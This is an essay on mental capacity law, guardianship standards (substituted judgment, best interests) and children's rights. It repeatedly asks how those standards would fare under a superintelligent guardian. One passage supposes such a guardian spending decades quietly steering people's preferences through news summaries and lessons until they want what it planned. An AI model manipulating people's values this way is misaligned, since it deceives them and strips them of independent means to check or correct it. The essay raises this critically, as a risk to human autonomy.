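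Many states have kept substitute decision-making. Canada entered a reservation to Article 12 mainly to protect it, according to *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws and Policies in High-Income Countries?* A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the Committee still cites its 2014 comment when criticizing guardianship laws, most recently North Korea's.

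### Whether the bar should rise with the stakes

Understanding and reasoning come in degrees, so a yes-or-no test of capacity needs a cut-off. Incapacity is common enough that the choice of cut-off affects many people. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis in which 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity for medical decisions, compared with 26 per cent of hospital inpatients on medical wards and 44 per cent of nursing home residents.

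In *Re T*, an English case from before the Act, the court held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that argued for or against this idea, of which 22 supported it. Suppose assessors could score decision-making ability out of 100, and Ruth scored 60. Supporters might require 40 for choosing between two similar antibiotics and 75 for refusing a life-saving operation, so Ruth could make only the first choice. Another 12 defended only a weaker view, on which the cut-off stays at, say, 50, but assessors need stronger evidence that Ruth is above it when more is at stake. The other seven endorsed neither view.

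One argument for requiring more ability when the stakes are higher is that this balances two possible mistakes, which are letting someone without capacity come to harm and overruling someone who has it. But the argument supports the weaker view that higher stakes change how sure Ruth's doctors must be that she has capacity, not how much ability she needs. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth has capacity, *H* the harm done if her doctors defer to her and she lacks it, and *A* the wrong done if they overrule her and she has it. The expected loss from deferring is (1 − *p*)*H* and the expected loss from overruling her is *pA*, so her doctors should defer if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *A*). They need to be more than 50 per cent sure that she has capacity if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than 90 per cent sure if the harm is nine times as bad as the wrong.

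The English Act does not allow even this much. The standard of proof is the same for every decision, and the burden is always on the person who says that Ruth lacks capacity.

Eleven of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed object that a standard of capacity that rises with risk treats consent and refusal differently. Because accepting dialysis is safe and refusing it is deadly, C might have had the capacity to accept it but not to refuse it. Den Hartogh (2015) replies in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that the patient's task is to choose between the two options, and she either has capacity for that whole choice or does not.

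This reply resolves the logical problem, but in practice doctors have little reason to test the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. C refused dialysis on 29 September, and a psychiatrist concluded that she could not weigh the information. Later that day, after an hour's discussion and some persuasion from her father and a friend, she consented. The hospital did not ask a court whether she had the capacity to consent.

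Critics also argue that an assessor who dislikes a patient's choice can keep raising the standard for capacity until the patient fails. A promise to respect the decisions of everyone with capacity is then worth very little. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described shifting the threshold in this way when the risks were high. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist established that her risk of choking was lower than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other support may have helped her, but the lower risk of choking would not have improved her reasoning.

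Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defends requiring more competence for riskier decisions as a way to protect people with unusual values. In his example, Maude wants a surgeon to amputate her leg because she thinks she would be more comfortable without it. She has to show that she can acquire knowledge, reason about how to achieve her aims, and form and revise a life plan, all to a level that matches the risk. Once she has, nobody may stop her, delay her or keep testing her. This gives Maude more freedom than many doctors would, but she has to prove her competence first, whereas the English Act would have presumed it.

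Fogal and Schwan would drop the yes-or-no concept of capacity and have clinicians use a different measure of a patient's autonomy to decide whose choice should prevail. That might be more candid about what clinicians already do. But C was protected because, once she had capacity, her doctors' concern for her welfare no longer counted. Patients would have less protection if their autonomy were one consideration among several.

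Requiring more ability for decisions with higher stakes would be especially dangerous under a superintelligent guardian. Humans might still be allowed to choose between two antibiotics but lose the right to make any decision that affected their survival.

### When the assessor is far abler than everyone else

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles ordinary adults to restrict the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good, for instance by not letting them sign contracts. If this is because ordinary adults are better at foreseeing consequences, then a brilliant person may restrict an ordinary one for the same reason. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Wikler considered a future where most people have used technology to become much more intelligent. He argued that this majority would be justified in restricting the unenhanced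 minority, on the same grounds that ordinary people now use to restrict people with intellectual disabilities.

Ordinary people can try to avoid this conclusion by treating competence as a threshold, as Wikler proposed. On this view, people are competent if they can manage the tasks of life, such as renting a home and looking after money. Greater intelligence then gives nobody authority over them, just as a driver who has passed her test need not give her keys to a better driver.

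But society determines how hard those tasks are. The same person, with the same mental abilities, may cope well on a farm and badly in a large city. Suppose enhanced people wrote every lease in 900 clauses because they could understand them at a glance and found shorter leases imprecise. An ordinary tenant would regularly sign away things she needed. She would then fall below the threshold, and the enhanced people could give the same reason for appointing her a guardian that courts give today when someone cannot follow a two-page lease.

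Wikler is right that the threshold can move, but complexity does not always raise it. New technology is often easier to use than what it replaced. Ruth regained control of her medicines with the help of a phone, which is far more complicated than a pill box. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, responding to an extract from Wikler, pointed out that many adults with developmental disabilities vote, marry and have careers in modern society if they get the support they need. The number of people who fall below the threshold therefore depends partly on how much help others are willing to give.

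This could work in humanity's favour, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at explaining things such as leases. Under a duty to take all practicable steps to help, a guardian that can explain more has less justification for taking over. The duty would end only where no explanation could succeed, as in Hinton's example of rats and prime numbers.

Gentzel replied to Wikler in 2023 that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow the enhanced to restrict people of normal competence. This is a sound reply to arguments that rely on superior intelligence alone. But Wikler can accept the principle and say that ordinary people would no longer be competent in a sufficiently demanding society. Liberals therefore need a threshold of competence that does not rise when other people become cleverer.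 One candidate is the ability Roberts describes to form and revise a life plan, since people keep that ability even when others make better plans.

Another candidate is the English Act's rule that the inability must result from an impairment. A healthy tenant who cannot follow the lease's 900 clauses has no impairment, so she may sign it, however foolish that is. The rule protects her by exempting her from a test that disabled people have to pass, which is part of the UN Committee's complaint. The rule also relies on a shared idea of what a normal mind can do. If nearly everyone had an enhanced memory, doctors might come to regard an unenhanced one as impaired.

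The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that moral status, the protection a being is owed for its own sake, also has a threshold. On his view, everyone with the capacities that make someone a person has full moral status, and having more of those capacities does not raise it. If he is right, an enhanced human or a superintelligence could not justify treating ordinary people as lesser beings just because they think more slowly.

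This threshold is hard to place. McMahan (2009) observes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee for organs that would save a human, but would never accept killing a human whose psychological capacities were no higher than the chimpanzee's. He thinks nobody has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. A threshold based on psychological capacities must either include the chimpanzee or exclude some humans. People have drawn the line just beneath their own species because it is convenient for them, so they cannot be confident that a superintelligence would draw it in the same place.

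Even if it did, equal moral status would not prevent wardship. Ruth's brother decided where she lived, although her life mattered as much as his.

Ordinary people keep the right to decide unwisely only as long as people of roughly similar ability set the threshold for each other. The legislators who wrote the English Act and the judges who apply it also make foolish decisions, and any of them could have a stroke like Ruth's, so they have personal reasons to keep the threshold low enough for ordinary people to meet. A superintelligent guardian would not meet this condition. It would never have to pass the test itself, many human decisions would look unwise to it, and it would have considerable control over how difficult the world was for humans to manage. Humans would keep the right to decide only if the superintelligence continued to apply a threshold they had set for themselves, even when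 it could see they were making a mistake.

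## How a guardian decides: best interests and substituted judgment

A finding that Ruth lacks capacity means someone else will decide for her, but it doesn't determine how they should decide. The law has two main standards. Under best interests, the guardian chooses what is best for the ward, all things considered. Under substituted judgment, the guardian chooses what the ward would have chosen, even if that is unwise. Both require the guardian to know a good deal about the ward, but only the ward could confirm a guess about her wishes, and she is often unable to.

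### Choosing as the ward would have chosen

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), an English court authorised a gift from the estate of an incompetent person, Hinde, to someone Hinde had no duty to support. According to Justice Liacos's opinion in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the court put itself as nearly as possible in Hinde's place and acted on the motives that would have moved Hinde. In 1969, a Kentucky court let surgeons remove a kidney from an incompetent donor. It reasoned that the donor and recipient would both benefit because of their relationship, and presumed that the donor would have agreed if competent. Other people stood to gain in both cases, so the standard has never been only a way of respecting the ward.

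Courts began to apply substituted judgment to dying patients in the 1970s. Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, had stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods and was in a persistent vegetative state, unaware of her surroundings. Her father wanted authority to have her respirator disconnected. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), Chief Justice Hughes of New Jersey imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the machine. The court was less sure whether she would, because it thought her friends' memories of her remarks were too weak to prove anything. It let her family make their best guess, partly because it thought the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness.

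Most people's choices are poor evidence of what someone very unlike them would choose. Joseph Saikewicz, 67, had a profound intellectual disability, had lived in state institutions since 1923, and communicated through gestures and grunts. When he developed leukaemia, chemotherapy had a 30 to 40 per cent chance of producing a remission, which would probably last between 2 and 13 months. Without treatment he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. Most patients who can choose accept chemotherapy.

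Liacos replied that those patients know why they are suffering. He said a fair comparison would involve people who knew only that something painful would happen to them in a strange place, perhaps under restraint, for reasons they could not understand. The Massachusetts court therefore asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent but took into account his present and future incompetence, and it approved withholding the treatment.

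Saikewicz had never been competent, so nobody could have known what he would have wanted if he were. The pain and fear that chemotherapy would cause him decided the case, and a guardian applying best interests would also have considered them. New York's highest court was more candid in *In re Storar* (1981). According to the survey of state cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the New York court called it unrealistic to ask what a man with a lifelong profound disability would want if he were competent, and refused to let him bleed to death for lack of transfusions that caused no excessive pain.

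Under *In re Conroy* (1985), a New Jersey decision, whether a surrogate (anyone who decides on a patient's behalf) could refuse treatment depended on the evidence of the patient's wishes. Clear evidence that the patient would have refused was enough. If there was only some trustworthy evidence, the suffering of continued life also had to markedly outweigh its satisfactions. If there was none, the patient's suffering had to make treatment inhumane. Otherwise, doctors should preserve life. The rule is closer to a best-interests standard when there is less evidence of what the patient wanted.

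How much proof a court requires can matter more than whether it applies best interests or substituted judgment. Nancy Cruzan told a housemate that, if sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". In 1983 a car crash left her in a vegetative state, and her parents later asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, and its supreme court ruled that the remark was too unreliable.

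The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allowed this rule. It argued that somebody may later correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but not a mistaken decision to end it. This understates the harm of continuing. Medical experts had testified that Cruzan could live for another thirty years, and if treatment continued against her will, nobody could give those years back to her family or undo what had happened to her body. The Court's better argument was that a state may demand evidence that came from the patient herself, to guard against surrogates who do not act to protect her.

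### Choosing what is best

English law uses a best-interests test that takes account of the ward's own wishes and values. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and to encourage her to take part in the decision as far as is reasonably practicable. The decision-maker must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her. Where practicable and appropriate, they must consult her carers and others interested in her welfare. When the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, they must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. The Act does not rank these factors, so two people can apply it conscientiously and reach different decisions.

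The judges who considered David James's treatment disagreed. James had been a professional musician for over 50 years. An infection he caught in hospital in 2012 led to organ failure, a stroke and months on a ventilator. He could no longer make medical decisions, but he kissed his wife, turned the pages of a newspaper and appeared to enjoy videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that, if he got worse, doctors could withhold three harsh treatments: drugs to raise his blood pressure, artificial filtering of his blood and resuscitation.

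The first judge refused because he thought the hospital's case undervalued James's close family life. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Sir Alan Ward thought treatment was futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least easing the underlying illness, and held that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden held that if a patient's wishes were in doubt, the court should assume the patient would act as a reasonable person would. James died on 31 December 2012, and his widow appealed.

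Lady Hale (2013), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, rejected both approaches. She held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, and that "recovery" means returning to a quality of life that the patient would find worthwhile, even if he remains very ill. One specialist had first advised against continuing even James's existing treatment because he would never work as a musician again. Under Hale's approach, that reason would count only if it mattered that much to James himself. The Supreme Court still left the Court of Appeal's order in place because James's condition had become much worse by the time the Court of Appeal made it.

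Hale said this was still a best interests test. A patient's wishes need not prevail, since even patients with capacity cannot demand whatever treatment they like. A guardian in England can therefore know what the ward would have chosen and still choose something else. English law thus defers less to the ward than substituted judgment does, but it also gives the guardian a reason to notice that the ward has changed.

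### One decision, three answers

Suppose that, years after her recovery, Ruth has a second and much worse stroke, and her kidneys fail. Hospital dialysis would mean needles and several hours in a chair three times a week, and would probably give her three more years. Without dialysis she would die within weeks. She cannot follow an explanation of the choice. She once visited a friend on dialysis and told her brother that she would never put up with it. Now she has forgotten the friend, loves sitting in her garden, and cries when she sees a needle.

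Substituted judgment favors refusing the dialysis. Ruth's brother has to ask what she would decide if she were lucid for a moment and knew all this, and her remark is the best evidence he has. The reasoning in Saikewicz's case also supports refusal, because she would not understand why people kept hurting her. But under a rule like Missouri's, one remark about a friend's illness would probably not be enough evidence to refuse, and Ruth would get the dialysis anyway.

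The best interests standard could easily favour treatment. The remark counts, but so does her present happiness, and the law strongly presumes that staying alive is good for her. Her brother might agree to a month's trial of dialysis and stop it if her distress during sessions outweighed her enjoyment of life between them.

In supported decision-making, Ruth's friends would first try to find out what she can decide now. One of them takes her to see the dialysis unit and gives her photographs to point at. On each visit she pushes away the picture of the needle and points to her own house. A nurse realises that Ruth could have a different kind of dialysis, which a machine can carry out at home overnight through a soft tube in the abdomen. When the nurse shows her the equipment, Ruth is calm and nods. Her brother had been trying to decide whether she should have dialysis, but her main objection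 was to the needles and the hospital.

A good guardian under the English Act might have found the same solution, since section 4 also requires the guardian to try to involve her. But if Ruth had pointed to a different picture every day, her friends would have had to decide whether her old remark or her present contentment mattered more, and supporting her would not have settled that question.

### How well people and machines can guess

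Many relatives have even less to go on than Ruth's brother. Researchers test them by asking patients what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a 2006 review that pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that they scored 79 per cent on scenarios involving the patient's current health but only 58 per cent on scenarios involving dementia, a condition that often makes surrogates necessary. Tossing a coin would score 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question.

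Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' preferences no better than next of kin did, and doctors did worse than either. Discussing those preferences beforehand did not improve predictions, and according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), it seems only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they do not know. Surrogates may err partly because they consult their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney asked 153 people in relationships about end-of-life decisions, and the participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves. Written instructions from the patient would be better evidence, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people leave none, and that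 the instructions people do leave often fail to cover the situation that arises.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Most of these scenarios were easier than the rest, and many gave no figures, so the rule had to treat a description such as "unlikely" as a bad prognosis. Even so, the result counts against the idea that families are the best judges because they know the patient, since the rule did just as well using no information about the individual patient.

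Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, large surveys would record people's characteristics, values and experiences along with the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would use the results to predict an incapacitated patient's choice. Critics object that a patient's age or ethnicity is the wrong basis for a decision about her in particular. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version called P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). A developer would fine-tune (further train) a large language model on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts.

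P4 was a proposal and had no accuracy figure to compare with the surrogates' 68 per cent. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) supports the idea, noting that many decisions have no medically superior option and depend on how the patient would weigh the risks. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects it and proposes a different AI tool. In practice, P4's usefulness would depend on what the patient had written. If Ruth had written a lot about dialysis, her brother could read it himself, and if she had posted only photographs of her garden, a model would have little to learn from. P4 would be most useful if her views were implicit in thousands of messages that nobody had time to read.

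Any such predictor is also hard to validate. Researchers can compare its predictions with what healthy people say they would want, but not with what those people would want after a stroke. A model could predict 95 per cent of questionnaire answers correctly and still be badly wrong about patients whose illness has changed them.

Even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice is not her consent. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the factual question. Consent is something a person does, and it changes what others may do to her. If a bank correctly predicts that a customer would accept a loan, she still owes it nothing until she signs. This objection to predictors is weak when the patient is in a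 coma, because a relative's guess is not her consent either, but it is strong when the person can still answer. A government that could predict every vote would have no right to cancel the election, because voters are entitled to decide the result and some might change their minds before voting.

### Substituted judgment for a species

Coherent extrapolated volition applies substituted judgment to everyone at once. Price and Vold discuss it as a way to set a moral machine's goals. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out the idea, distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would follow his volition rather than his decision.

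Yudkowsky would have a superintelligence work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects wishes based on factual mistakes. Thinking faster lets people finish arguments that would otherwise take them centuries. If a cruel man wishes he were kinder, the machine works out what he would want if he were. Growing up together means that the machine also predicts how people would influence one another. It then acts where their wishes agree, and it needs less agreement to block an action than to approve one.

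The argument for idealising people's wishes is that their actual wishes include their errors. A machine that had permanently enforced what most people wanted in 1816 would have preserved cruelties that their descendants abolished. But the court that imagined Karen Quinlan awake for a moment added only lucidity and knowledge of her condition, whereas Yudkowsky's steps change the person and can conflict with one another.

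Ruth's lifelong refusal of blood transfusions shows how knowing more and becoming the person she wishes she were could push her decision in opposite directions. If her religion is false, a Ruth who knew more might accept the blood. But Ruth may wish she were more devout, and a Ruth closer to that ideal would refuse it even more firmly. The order of these changes also matters, because if the machine gives her the knowledge first, she may stop wanting to be devout, and if it strengthens her faith first, she may dismiss the knowledge. Her brother's duty not to substitute his religious values for hers is simpler, since it protects the beliefs she actually has.

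Philosophers who write about paternalism also have to choose how to idealise a person's wishes. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. He has capacity and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has made him forget his real values. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a person's "true self", which others infer mainly from long-held values, from an "ideal self" with a fuller imagination or more coherent values. Mr R.'s true self apparently wants to live. It is harder to tell what his ideal self wants, because he now knows what paralysis is like and did not when he spoke to his wife.

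Ben-Moshe argues that overriding someone is easier to justify by his own deeper values than by other people's. That is plausible, but appealing to his values also makes overriding him more tempting. An intern who imposed her own values on Mr R. would know she was opposing him, whereas one who believes she speaks for his true self can treat his objections as symptoms. The law lets Mr R. refuse because he has capacity, and the intern does not get to decide which self is the true one.

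To guard against this danger, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be wary of conclusions that were uncertain, self-contradictory, or at a great "distance" from people, meaning hard to explain to them as they are now. Ben-Moshe similarly asks whether the person could come to accept the standard through deliberation, or only through a non-rational conversion. These tests are the best safeguards in the two accounts because they give the actual person a say. However, they assume that the explanation leaves her free to disagree.

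### When the guardian shapes the ward's preferences

A guardian influences what the ward comes to want. Saikewicz had spent over fifty years in institutions, and one reason for not treating him was that treatment would disrupt an environment where he felt secure. The superintendent of his institution was one of the people who brought the case. Nothing suggests the superintendent acted badly, but when an institution has determined almost everything a person has experienced, that person's preferences partly reflect the institution.

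A superintelligent guardian could have the same kind of influence over everyone. Suppose it wants people to move from the countryside to cities, where it can look after them more easily, and most of them object. Instead of overruling them, it could spend thirty years making city life look slightly better in every news summary, school lesson and casual conversation it provides. By then most people want to move, and it lets them. A reviewer applying either standard would find little to object to, even though the guardian had wanted this outcome from the start.

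The guardian might not need secrecy. It could sincerely explain why people should want what it planned to give them, and most might come to agree. Yudkowsky's "distance" would then shrink to nothing, even if the plan was bad.

Changing someone's preferences is not always wrong. Ruth's friends changed hers by showing her a picture of equipment she had never seen, and a doctor who corrects a patient's mistake may change the patient's preferences too. What Ruth's friends did was legitimate because she could have pushed the new picture away as well, and her brother and the nurse would have seen her do it. If the guardian supplies the information, interprets the ward's response and reports that she is content, her reported contentment proves very little.

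Missouri's strict rule looks wiser in this light than it did in Nancy Cruzan's case, because a guardian could not have produced evidence of the person's wishes that dates from before the guardianship. Humanity could keep similar evidence, such as records of what people valued before a superintelligence held power over them. But old records would bind people to views they might have outgrown for good reasons, and the guardian would decide whether they had outgrown those views or been led away from them.

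Both standards require that the ward's values can be known independently of the guardian. Ruth's friends, her nurse and Ruth herself could contradict her brother, and others could check his claims against her letters. Under a superintelligent guardian, people's values would probably be independently knowable at first, but less so as people who had grown up in its care replaced those who remembered wanting something else. This independence could last only if people kept ways of forming and recording their values that the guardian did not control. The guardian would have to leave those alone even when it was sure it could improve them.

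## The ward's own voice: children's rights and growing capacity

Children form most of their values while somebody else is in charge of them, so no court can look for evidence of what a child wanted before the guardianship began, the way Missouri did with Nancy Cruzan. Instead, the law gives children a say during the guardianship, and that say counts for more as they get older. But for most of childhood, an adult who has listened to a child may still decide against her.

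### Protection joined to a voice

The 1989 UN *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which nearly every state has ratified, contains both halves of this arrangement. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. This standard is weaker than the rule in English custody cases, where the child's welfare comes first, because other considerations can still outweigh a primary one.

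Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect the right of parents and guardians to guide the child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The guidance concerns "the exercise by the child" of her own rights, so the parent is helping her use rights she already has. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, interprets this to mean that children should take over the use of their rights as they become able to manage it. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views may express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

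The Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors the Convention and interprets it in documents called general comments. General Comment 12 (2009) tells states to presume that a child can form a view, so she does not have to prove it first, and adds that her age alone cannot determine how much her view matters. General Comment 14 (2013) says that nobody can properly assess a child's best interests without hearing her, and that a decision-maker who goes against her views must explain why.

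Suppose Ruth's niece Leah is 12 and her parents have divorced. Her mother wants to take her to a city 500 kilometres away, and Leah wants to stay with her father. The judge hears that Leah has close friends, sings in a choir, and is allowed to stay up until midnight at her father's. Her friends and the choir deserve more weight than the late bedtime. Leah's wish should settle the case if the two homes are otherwise about equally good, but not if her father drinks heavily and drives her to school. The judge would then have to give her that reason, and not just write that she is only 12.

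Due weight therefore governs how an adult reaches a decision but does not guarantee a particular result. This makes it easy to fake. A judge who made up his mind before meeting Leah can still write a respectful paragraph about her wishes, and an appeal court would struggle to tell whether he had really considered them.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child has recently turned to what children can do when adults ignore their rights. It was still working on General Comment 27, on access to justice, when its members discussed it at a webinar in February 2026, according to the University of Geneva's *The Right of the Child to Access Justice and Effective Remedy* (2026). It had adopted the comment by 18 October, when Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission welcomed it. The Committee's *Draft general comment No. 27* (2025) gave children a say in whether a claim is brought for them. If Leah's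 father wanted to bring a claim in her name, adults would have to consider whether she wanted one, and she might change her mind at any point. The draft also called for laws on who can bring a claim before a court to recognise children's evolving capacities. Norway's human rights institution, NIM, asked the Committee in its *Submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2025) to clarify when states must appoint a separate representative because the parents are failing to act in the child's best interests.

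At least 7,215 children took part in consultations on the comment, according to Child Rights Connect's *General Comments*. The draft reports that, for children, fairness depends as much on how someone deals with a problem as on the outcome. This is some evidence that a hearing is worthwhile even for a child who loses. But the draft notes that many children never think of speaking up, because they fear reprisals and depend on adults for support.

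### When the child's answer is enough

In December 1980, the British government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, sued to have the advice declared unlawful, although nobody suggested that any of her daughters wanted contraception. She won in the Court of Appeal, but the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

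Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. He held that parents have rights over a child only so far as they need them to carry out their duties to the child and to others in the family. The Court of Appeal had relied on an 1883 case in which a father restricted his 17-year-old daughter's contact with her mother, though nobody had alleged anything against the mother's character. Fraser dismissed that case as a historical curiosity. He preferred Lord Denning's description of custody as a "dwindling right", which "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

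Fraser and Lord Scarman, both in the majority, described the child's position differently. Under Fraser's test, a doctor may go ahead without the parents if the girl understands his advice, he cannot persuade her to involve them, she is very likely to have sex anyway, her health will probably suffer without contraception, and her best interests require it. Because of the last condition, the parent's veto passes largely to the doctor. The MDU's *Gillick competence* quotes Scarman as holding that the parental right "yields" to the child's own right to decide once she has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her mind on the matter. His wording seems to give the veto to the child, which would let her refuse treatment as well as accept it.

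The Court of Appeal ruled out that second reading in *Re W (a minor) (medical treatment: courts jurisdiction)* (1992). A 16-year-old girl with anorexia refused to move to a specialist hospital. A 1969 statute made a 16-year-old's consent to treatment as effective as an adult's, and the court had to decide whether it also gave her an absolute right to refuse. The judges ordered the move, partly because anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice.

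The judges went further and held that no minor has an absolute right to refuse treatment, even a teenager whose judgement is intact. As The Independent's *Law Report* (1992) summarised the ruling, either the court or anyone with parental responsibility can give the consent that the minor withholds. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from a lawsuit. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from the patient, a parent or the court. A competent teenager's consent is therefore enough to protect the doctor, but their refusal doesn't stop the doctor from relying on consent from a parent or the court. Donaldson also described the court's *parens patriae* powers as "theoretically limitless".

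A 17-year-old with C's reasons for refusing dialysis and C's chance of recovery could therefore have been given it against her will. Something similar had already happened in *Re E*, which the University of Sussex (2024) lists among court rulings on children's treatment. In September 1990, a judge made E, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia, a ward of court and allowed doctors to give him blood despite his refusal. The judge found that E did not fully understand what dying would be like, but had not thought it right to question him about how frightening it would be. An English doctor would have to try to explain before treating Ruth as incapable. In E's case, the adults who made the final decision also decided how much he should have to face about dying before his answer could count.

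E kept his faith. When he turned 18 he refused further transfusions, as any adult may, and died. The court had given him time to change his mind, but it did so by authorizing treatment he believed to be wrong. Many 15-year-olds do change their minds, so the fact that E didn't proves little about whether the judge was right.

### What the evidence on maturity supports

Knowing when children mature helps adults decide when to hand over decisions. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity only after 18. The researchers proposed different legal ages for different purposes, with a lower one for decisions that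 people can make calmly.

On this evidence, *Gillick* looks sound but *Re W* looks too broad. Someone who has several days to consider an operation, and a doctor to answer questions, will rely mainly on the ability that matures first, so a typical 16-year-old should decide about as well as an adult. But a decision made in fear and pain, or a refusal under pressure from parents or a congregation, may depend on the ability that matures later.

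The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. It also reports averages, which are useful for setting a voting age but much less useful for judging one girl's capacity in a clinic. *Gillick* avoids this by having the doctor assess each girl individually.

### Keeping the future open

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a different reason for overruling children, one that also limits parents. He argued that children already have some rights they can use only as adults, which he called rights-in-trust. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but somebody who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Similarly, parents who arrange that their daughter can only be a farmer's wife make a decision that belongs to the woman she will become.

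Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents who wanted to preserve their way of life take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg worried that children who have prepared for only one life cannot later choose another, and he wanted education to leave them with as many opportunities as possible.

Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no childhood can leave everything open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will not also become a gymnast. If her parents instead have her try each activity for a month to keep her options open, she will not become good at any of them.

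This defeats the demand for as many opportunities as possible, but Feinberg's argument does not depend on that demand. It only has to forbid parents from closing off so much that the adult cannot leave the life they picked for her. The violinist can train as a nurse at 18, but a woman whose parents never let her learn to read will find that far harder. This weaker version leaves the line between the two cases vague, and the Amish children, who could read and had a trade, are somewhere near it.

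Feinberg's argument also supports the judge's decision in *Re E*, since death would have ended all of E's future choices. But it justified overruling E only until he turned 18. A superintelligent guardian could use the same reasoning to forbid mountaineering, dangerous research or an unwise constitution, since each might close off something people would later value. Without an equivalent age of majority for humanity, the guardian could preserve people's options indefinitely without ever letting them choose one.

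### What a hearing is worth without a veto

Leah's hearing helps her even if she loses. The judge learns about the choir and has to give reasons that someone else can criticise, and Leah knows that he took her seriously. A judge who has listened to her may also find it harder to dismiss her.

Most of the benefit of hearing a child depends on the judge's limitations. A superintelligent guardian that could predict people's answers would learn little by asking them. It could also give excellent reasons for any decision, and people might be unable to tell whether those were its real reasons. They might still value being asked and given reasons, as the children in the consultations valued fair treatment, but this would not change what happened to them.

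A veto works even when the guardian already knows the ward's view and is sure it is mistaken. This also makes a veto dangerous, as the deaths of C and E show. The law has sometimes given children a veto over part of their lives long before they could manage all their own affairs. William Blackstone, whom Scarman quoted in *Gillick*, recorded that a boy of 14 could choose his own guardian, although he would not come of age until 21.

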